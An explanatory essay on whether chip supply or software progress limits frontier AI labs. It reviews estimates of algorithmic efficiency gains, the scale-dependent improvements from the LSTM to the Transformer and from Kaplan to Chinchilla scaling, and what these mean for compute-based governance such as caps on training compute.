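# Whether chips or software limit frontier AI labs, and what follows for compute governance

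## What it would mean for chips or software to be the bottleneck

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They improve their models by using more computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. They also use better software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the ideas behind them, which come from people and increasingly from AI systems. Governments can restrict chips much more easily than ideas, so whether chips or software is holding the labs back matters for policy. Compute governance is the practice of steering AI development by monitoring, restricting or allocating computing power. It is more effective if labs cannot advance without more chips than if they can make up for a shortage with better software.

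People close to the industry give opposite answers. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay that the venture capital firm published in 2025, put talent first: compute had become more abundant, and star researchers were signing pay packages like those of professional athletes. Those who put algorithms first often point to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with limited access to advanced chips, whose releases contained algorithms that gave frontier performance without frontier compute, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, and much of the public data on the subject comes from it.)

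On the other side, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that frontier labs feared they had spent too little on compute. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August podcast with the analyst Dylan Patel, discussed a stronger version of this view, in which those two companies could come to control most of the world's usable computing power because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. On this view, they spend the revenue from their chips on more chips, which widens their lead.

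These claims conflict less than they seem to. The labs Albergotti described were short of chips in part because customer demand had surged, and a lab can have too few chips to serve its customers but enough to invent better models. To sort out the claims, we need to know how labs use their chips.

### How a lab turns chips, data and people into a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. People supply the expertise to combine them. Researchers first choose a design, including the model's size, the data and the training method. Chips then process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. After further training, the lab runs many copies of the finished model for its users.

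Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which labs measure in tokens (small pieces of words). Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Researchers track this stage by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Post-training follows and relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Among other things, models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

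Computing work is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is a total. To convert that total into money, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the run's FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice. It then converts the result into hours and multiplies by the hourly price of a chip. The paper uses a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For example, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for about 39 days, and costs nearly $190 million.

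Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, called H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips. Denain and Wu note, for instance, that Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth.

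A lab divides its chips among three uses:

- final training, the run that produces a model for release;
- research, which includes experiments, trial runs, the generation of synthetic data and models that never come out;
- serving, also called inference, where the finished model answers users' requests.

Final training runs get most of the public attention but use a small part of the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million). It also estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between serving and research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and final training runs. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

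Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public, and final runs took 12.3% of it at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a higher share of actual operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio held in 2025, final runs took very roughly a twentieth of its total compute spending that year. Outsiders can seldom check such splits, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track.

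### Effective compute

To compare chips with software one needs a common scale. The usual one starts from a simple question: how much training compute does it take to reach a given level of capability? Better software lowers the amount. If a new method reaches the old result with a quarter of the FLOP, its compute efficiency gain is 4, and the lab can use the saving to go further with the chips it has. Epoch AI accordingly defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute:

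E = A × C

Here C is training compute in FLOP, A is software efficiency relative to some starting date, and E is the compute the lab would have needed with that date's software. A run of 10^25 FLOP with A = 4 matches a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the old software.

In this formula the two inputs are perfect substitutes, since doubling either one doubles E. But the formula leaves out what each doubling requires, and it treats A as a single number that holds for runs of every size. Epoch AI flags the second point as a simplification, because some improvements give a bigger gain in bigger runs, in which case A partly depends on C. Chips also affect E indirectly through A, because labs raise A through research, and research uses chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a team short of chips cannot test its ideas, and that chips are wasted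 if nobody has a good experiment to run on them.

### A bottleneck is a matter of the margin

The bottleneck is the input for which a small increase would speed progress most per dollar over a stated period. People often mistake it for the input that accounts for most of the progress so far, but the effects of past spending may be a poor guide to the effects of further spending.

Suppose a lab raises its software efficiency 27-fold and its training compute 8-fold over three years, so its effective compute grows 216-fold. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives software log 27 / log 216, or 61%. That share doesn't determine what the lab should buy with an extra $100 million in the coming year. The best purchase depends on whether its researchers have a long queue of promising experiments and too few chips to run them, or its chips stand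 idle for lack of good ideas. The table gives made-up returns for both cases.

| Extra $100 million goes to | Gain in effective compute if experiments are queuing | Gain in effective compute if chips are idle |
|---|---|---|
| More researchers | 2% | 15% |
| More chips for experiments | 15% | 2% |
| A larger final training run | 10% | 10% |

Although software produced most of the past gains, a lab's current bottleneck could be either research chips or people. It is research chips if experiments are waiting for them, and people if chips are sitting idle.

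Spending shares also don't reliably identify the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns. But a lab that could buy everything freely at the market price would shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. It would then have no bottleneck in the strict sense, however large its chip bill. Epoch AI also reports that leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, which is stronger evidence because bottlenecks appear where money cannot quickly buy more. The pay packages that Sequoia Capital described are the same sort of evidence for talent, since salaries rise like that when firms bid for people whose number cannot grow quickly.

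The answer can also differ between a lab's three uses of compute. Chips look scarce in serving. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The answer is less clear for final training. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, yet GPT-5, released in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that this broke a pattern in which each whole-numbered generation used around 100 times more than the last. OpenAI's total number of chips is therefore very unlikely to have set the size of that run. Research is the contested case because the two inputs depend on each other there.

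Chip shortages may also affect leading labs and followers differently. A leading lab must use compute on many experiments that fail. A follower can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leader's own models, and so put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax's 22.6% share is consistent with this but Z.ai's 12.3% is not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw much from three companies. Leaders, for their part, can run the large tests that show whether an algorithm works at scale, and they probably employ the best researchers, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. Still, a shortage of chips may hinder a follower's copying less than a leader's search for new methods.

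Chip supply limits a state differently from a single lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI computing power equal to around 20 million H100s by May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world total in 2025, so a single lab can grow for some time by outbidding other users, even if no new factories are built. The world as a whole can't grow this way, and neither can a country whose companies are barred from buying.

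Finally, whether chips are the bottleneck depends on the period in question. Over a few months, a lab's supply of chips is close to fixed, and most of what it can change is how well it uses them. A significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the largest data centres take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a figure of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster. Over several years, though, supply can grow a great deal. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Two people may well agree, then, even if one says that chips limit the labs this year and the other says that they will not in 2030.

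### Why compute attracts regulators

The original case for compute governance rests more on how easily governments can control chips than on how much chips contribute to AI. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that make chips easier to control.

Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, by their calculation, and clusters have grown a great deal since: xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Chips are also excludable, which means that their owner can keep others from using them, and no two users can have the same computing power at the same moment. An algorithm, once public, costs almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access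 to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. And very few firms make them, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, producing most of the advanced ones. The other inputs score worse, and so does the finished model:

| Rating by Sastry and colleagues | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
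| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They argue that these properties would let a government do three things. It could see who is developing advanced AI, for example by requiring reports of large training runs. It could direct computing power towards some projects and away from others. It could also enforce rules, in the extreme by making dangerous runs physically impossible without several parties' consent. They acknowledge that someone might hide a data centre underground, and that finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing.

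Even if governments can control compute, doing so would achieve little unless capability follows compute. Sastry and colleagues say that, all else equal, the amount of compute is one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. They have good evidence for this. Researchers have measured "scaling laws" in which pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Developers have also invested their own money on the strength of this relationship, and the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

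But software improves over time. In E = A × C, a regulator can count C, while capability depends on E. Suppose, for illustration, that A triples every year. Under a fixed cap on C, effective compute still triples every year, and after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the capped amount to build what once required all of it. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the risks to compute governance and describe training compute as only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

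Caputo raises the related objection that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft in early 2025 was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities, just as labs were turning to "reasoning" models that gain much of their ability outside pretraining. This is a strong objection to legal thresholds that count pretraining FLOP, but a weaker one to controls on the chips themselves, since reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also run on chips.

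How much a policy relies on the premise depends on the government's goal. To identify companies near the frontier, a government needs only a rough ranking at a single date, and the heaviest users of compute make a sensible shortlist. Holding capability below a fixed ceiling is harder, because the government must also know how fast A is rising and lower the compute cap to match. To slow AI progress as a whole, it would need chips to be the scarce input in the research that produces new software. A limit on the size of final training runs would not restrict most of the chips used for that research.

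## Estimating the share of progress that comes from software

Outsiders cannot directly observe how fast software efficiency, the A in E = A × C, is rising. They estimate it from release dates, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and, for some models, rough estimates of training FLOP. They express the result as an annual factor, so software progress of 3× a year means that A triples in a year. In a review Epoch AI published in February 2026, the estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. Most come from one of two methods.

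### Following the cheapest model at a fixed capability

The simpler method starts from a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index. The analyst finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date, and the slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

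*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score fell for models from 2023 to 2025. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median fall across score levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. The fall was 8.6× a year at a score of 20, 210× at 25 and about 30,000× at 45. The last figure is extrapolated to a full year from six models released within seven months. Scher expected a fall of about 20× in the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

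One reader objected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute for their capability. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Models missing from the data are harder to deal with. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly took less compute, but there is no good estimate of its compute. The analysis therefore used Grok 3 as the starting point, which made the trend line steeper.

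Epoch AI's *revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study using this method, found that the choice of benchmark and performance threshold could change the answer about tenfold. If the threshold is easy, old designs soon reach it as compute grows, and software looks unimportant. If it is hard, old designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, so software seems to explain nearly all the progress.

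The method measures catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader. It is a poor guide to what made the best models better, but it is the right rate to worry about for a fixed cap on training compute, since it determines when a run below the cap can reproduce a capability that once required a run above it.

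### Fitting a model to compute, capability and date

The alternative is to write an equation for how capability depends on compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using a scaling law for pretraining loss in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress was 3× a year.

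Loss is seldom public, and any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores rise on a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because models overlap across benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

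They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. Newer models usually have both more compute and better software, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, where software stays constant. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so their central estimate is 6× a year.

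The answer is very sensitive to k. If more compute buys less capability, more of the observed improvement must have come from software. The paper's alternative calculations show how far the result can move:

| Basis for the estimate | Software progress per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the first LLaMA family | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
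| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Fixed-capability method | about 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The 2.7× figure is probably too low. Across all models, those with more compute also tend to have better software, so the slope attributes some of software's gains to compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

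Epoch AI's review gives a best guess for software progress of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, across all of training, including post-training. This is one author's judgement, and the review acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Its simplest check compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

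According to the review, it is somewhat reassuring that different approaches all point to rapid progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against relying on such agreement. It compares three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they match by coincidence, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one. Scher's estimate and the Rosetta Stone estimate also share much of their data. The range of 2× to 50× is therefore more useful than the central estimate of 10×.

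### How the estimates can go wrong

Developers of leading models often don't disclose training compute, and outsiders' estimates can be consistently too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In the Rosetta Stone equation, overestimating a model's compute by a factor of two lowers its estimated software quality by 0.168 × log 2, or 0.12, which equals nearly five months of software progress. If outsiders overestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones, the estimate of software progress will be too low.

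Post-training causes a different problem. A method that measures capability by loss, like the 2024 one, would show almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3, the pair that Lorica compared. Benchmark scores do capture the improvement, but there is little public data on post-training compute, and an analyst who leaves that compute out will count some of its effect as better software. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which raises their scores but isn't counted in the training total.

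Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, which makes software look better than it is in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capability twice, once using benchmarks that leading labs report publicly and once using benchmarks they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of frontier progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though the test would miss tuning that helps on both sets, such as training on all kinds of exam-style questions.

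Software gains are usually called "algorithmic progress", but that name is misleading if much of the gain comes from data. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, and it is hard to believe that changes in design alone could achieve that. The review concludes that better data accounts for much of the gap, as developers have moved from lightly filtered web text to heavily processed and partly synthetic text that suits the tasks they care about. Some of the gap may also come from improvements that help more in larger training runs.

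Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of data and model recipes by experiment. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

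That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The controlled experiment avoids most of the problems above, but its runs were far smaller than a frontier run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and they used only public methods and no post-training. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have room for mediocre text. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and an experiment at one small size cannot show this. The result is therefore good evidence that data matters a great deal, but weak evidence about the overall rate of software progress at the frontier.

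The split between data and algorithms matters for policy because a company can keep a dataset to itself more easily than an algorithm, and a rival may have to pay to rebuild the dataset.

### Labs differ in software quality

The 2024 equation treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if all labs had equally good software in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed that this can bias the result in either direction, because labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

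If the labs with the best software also collect the most data, the fit attributes gains from software to the quantity of data and so underestimates software progress. But if a lab with superior software collects only a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its rivals, the fit underestimates the value of large datasets and overestimates software progress.

In the equation, the data part of the loss is

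(B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

where D is the amount of data and t is the number of years since the start. B is a constant, β measures the benefit of more data and β_year the improvement with time. The estimated growth rate of data efficiency is β_year / β, so too small a β inflates it. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper's fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the paper overstates progress by a factor of about nine. Since this factor applies to an exponential growth rate, it would turn 3× a year into about 1.13× a year.

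That correction is very large, but it may well not hold. Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The method returned 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5, so both the direction and the size of the bias are uncertain.

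The Rosetta Stone method is less vulnerable to this problem because it estimates the value of compute within model families that share a training recipe. It still assumes that results from three families, all from one company, apply to other developers' models.

Labs seem to adopt major improvements at different times. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's rate made a similar jump only in late 2025. An analyst who fits one trend to the whole industry will mistake part of this difference between companies for a change over time.

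### From a rate to a share

Analysts can turn these rates into shares with the logarithmic split described earlier. If software efficiency grows by a factor a each year and training compute by a factor c, software's share of the growth in effective compute is

log a / (log a + log c)

| Software progress per year | Software's share if compute grows 4× a year | Software's share if compute grows 2× a year |
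|---|---|---|
| 2× | 33% | 50% |
| 6× | 56% | 72% |
| 10× | 62% | 77% |
| 50× | 74% | 85% |

The Rosetta Stone figures can be used to check the middle of this table. With k at 0.168, compute growth of 4× a year adds 0.23 units of capability a year, and software adds 0.30. The total of 0.53 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for the whole frontier, and software's share of the total is again 56%.

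Very different rates of software progress give fairly similar shares, because the share depends on the logarithm of the rate. A small change in the share therefore implies a large change in the rate. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. If compute grows 4× a year, raising the share from 60% to 80% means raising software progress from 8× to 256× a year. The higher guess is plausible only if training compute has been growing more slowly than 4× a year.

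### Why compute can still explain most of the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, all without reasoning training, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted

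log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures software progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

The last period's effect is 0.69, so shared progress was worth a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, in compute. The first and last periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year, well inside Epoch AI's interval. Software's share is small in Mertens and colleagues' results because compute grew so much, not because software progress was unusually slow. Their best early model, Llama 2 70B, used 10^23.9 FLOP, and their best late one, GPT-4.5, used 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The 7.5-fold software gain is only 19% of the total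 in logarithms. Had compute grown 4× a year over the same period, the same software gain would have been nearly half.

The two results can therefore both be true, but the compute figures behind the frontier comparison are shaky. The GPT-4.5 figure depends on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. A reader's comment under Scher's post puts it at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth as much. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the late frontier model, and reported that scaling was still the largest source of improvement. However, they entered DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which appears to count all of its parameters. Counting only the small part of the model that is active for any one token gives about a nineteenth of the compute. With their coefficient unchanged, scaling would then contribute about 0.5 to the log-odds instead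 of 1.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress, so the check looks much weaker than they suggest.

They also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten such models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

Their findings below the frontier are better supported. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15%, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold over the sample period. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Efficiency also varied widely between models from the same company. Models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. These findings agree with the high catch-up rates Scher found. Developers could learn to reproduce old capabilities with very little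 compute while still using far more to set new records. If so, a fixed compute cap would quickly become less effective even though the frontier still depended on chips.

### Gains in professional work

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to useful work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) instead measures how much models speed up professional tasks. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each additional year of model progress cut the time they took by about 8%, and Merali attributed 56% of the reduction to compute and 44% to algorithms.

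The calculation subtracts compute's contribution from the total yearly gain. In one regression, time fell by 0.083 log points for each year of later release. In another, it fell by 0.061 for each tenfold increase in training compute. Compute grew about 6.1× a year across the models, so it accounts for about 0.048 of the yearly gain, and the remaining 0.035 is algorithmic progress. Compute's share is therefore 58% and the algorithmic share 42%, which matches the split in the paper's discussion. Measured by the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain, software progress is nearly 4× a year.

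The agreement with other estimates is probably luck. The compute effect has a p-value of about 0.31, so the data are compatible with compute explaining none of the gain or all of it. The compute regression also leaves out release date. Since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, some of the gain attributed to compute may come from algorithms. The remainder left after subtracting compute's share includes anything else that changed, such as users' skill. Merali's experiment provides strong evidence that newer models save professionals time, but little evidence about why they do.

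### Why the share does not identify the bottleneck

A chip shortage can make software look more important. If software progress is 6× a year and a shortage cuts compute growth from 4× to 2×, software's share of progress rises from 56% to 72%, while growth in effective compute falls from 24× to 12× a year. Someone who judged the bottleneck by software's share would wrongly conclude that chips had become less important, even though the shortage had slowed progress.

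The split also assumes that software would have improved at the same rate with fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that investment in compute feeds into algorithmic progress, which in their model rules out runaway progress from software alone. Suppose, for illustration, that software's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The same shortage would then cut software progress from 6× to about 2.4× a year and growth in effective compute from 24× to about 5×. Software's share would stay at 56%.

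## Testing whether software gains depend on larger training runs

A chip shortage could slow software progress even if researchers kept having good ideas at the same rate. Some improvements, called scale-dependent improvements, reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in big training runs than in small ones, so their benefit stops growing if runs stop growing. To test for them, researchers train an old design and a new one at several sizes and check whether the compute efficiency gain stays constant or grows with scale.

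### Parallel and diverging lines

The result is easiest to see on a plot of pretraining loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. Once the analyst subtracts that part, the best runs of a given design fall roughly on a straight line that slopes downwards:

loss − irreducible loss = a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, a sets the height of the line and α its steepness. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between two such lines, since that is how much more compute the old design needs to reach the same loss. If both designs have the same α, the lines are parallel, and a method that halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP also halves it at 10^25. If the new design has a higher α, its line falls more steeply and the distance widens. The gain then grows in proportion to

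C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute that the new design uses. The lines can also cross, in which case a method that makes small models worse makes large ones better.

Most estimates of software progress assume that better software shifts the line relating capability to compute without steepening it. Ho and colleagues make this assumption in their Rosetta Stone estimate and leave the alternative for future work.

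### From the LSTM to the Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the test on designs from the past decade or so. The researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one at a time. Most were minor. A newer activation function improved efficiency by 1.17×, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Undoing four improvements together reduced efficiency by only 1.33×, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 3.55×. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overstate progress.

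They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: the modern Transformer, a "Retro" Transformer with those four improvements undone, and an LSTM. An LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs all below 10^17, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

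The lines for the two Transformers were almost parallel, with α at 0.093 and 0.089. The LSTM's α was only 0.067. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. In a revised version, the gains are 7.9× and 29×. With the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain by about 2.4.

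### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on a fixed budget, a larger model means less data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, that favoured larger models. Under it, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that the two should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Later work traced the 2020 rule's error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

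Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. Assuming the Chinchilla formula for loss was correct, they worked out the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule, then how much compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. The resulting gain is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7× at 10^23. The error therefore wasted little compute when runs were small, but would have wasted a much larger share as they grew.

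Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they treat as the budget of a leading model in 2023. In the revised version, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360×. The move from the LSTM to a Transformer under the Kaplan rule contributes 352× and the Chinchilla rebalancing 3.7×, which leaves about 2.6× for everything else. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a larger gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

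### Software progress as a by-product of buying chips

If these results hold at larger sizes, labs achieved much of their measured software progress by training bigger models. Suppose a lab that already uses Transformers buys ten times as many chips and changes nothing else. Its software efficiency relative to the LSTM rises 2.4-fold, and its effective compute rises 24-fold. Under the logarithmic split, 28% of that growth would count as software progress.

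The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only a few parts of the model for each token. They assume that this design gives a constant 2× gain over an ordinary Transformer, so the series shows no improvement over time against that baseline. Measured against an LSTM, it improves by about 63% a year.

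*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to estimate what would have happened without larger runs. That version put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400×. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155× comes from the Transformer, and researchers have since found little that helps much at that scale.

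Whether software gains depend on larger training runs affects how long a fixed cap on run size would work, because the cap becomes less effective as software improves. If a good part of the improvement came from growth in the runs, progress would slow once the cap took effect, and the cap would work for longer. Forethought argues that letting runs grow while trying to hold back new algorithms would be harder than it seems. It reasons that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much in today's larger runs that someone would surely notice.

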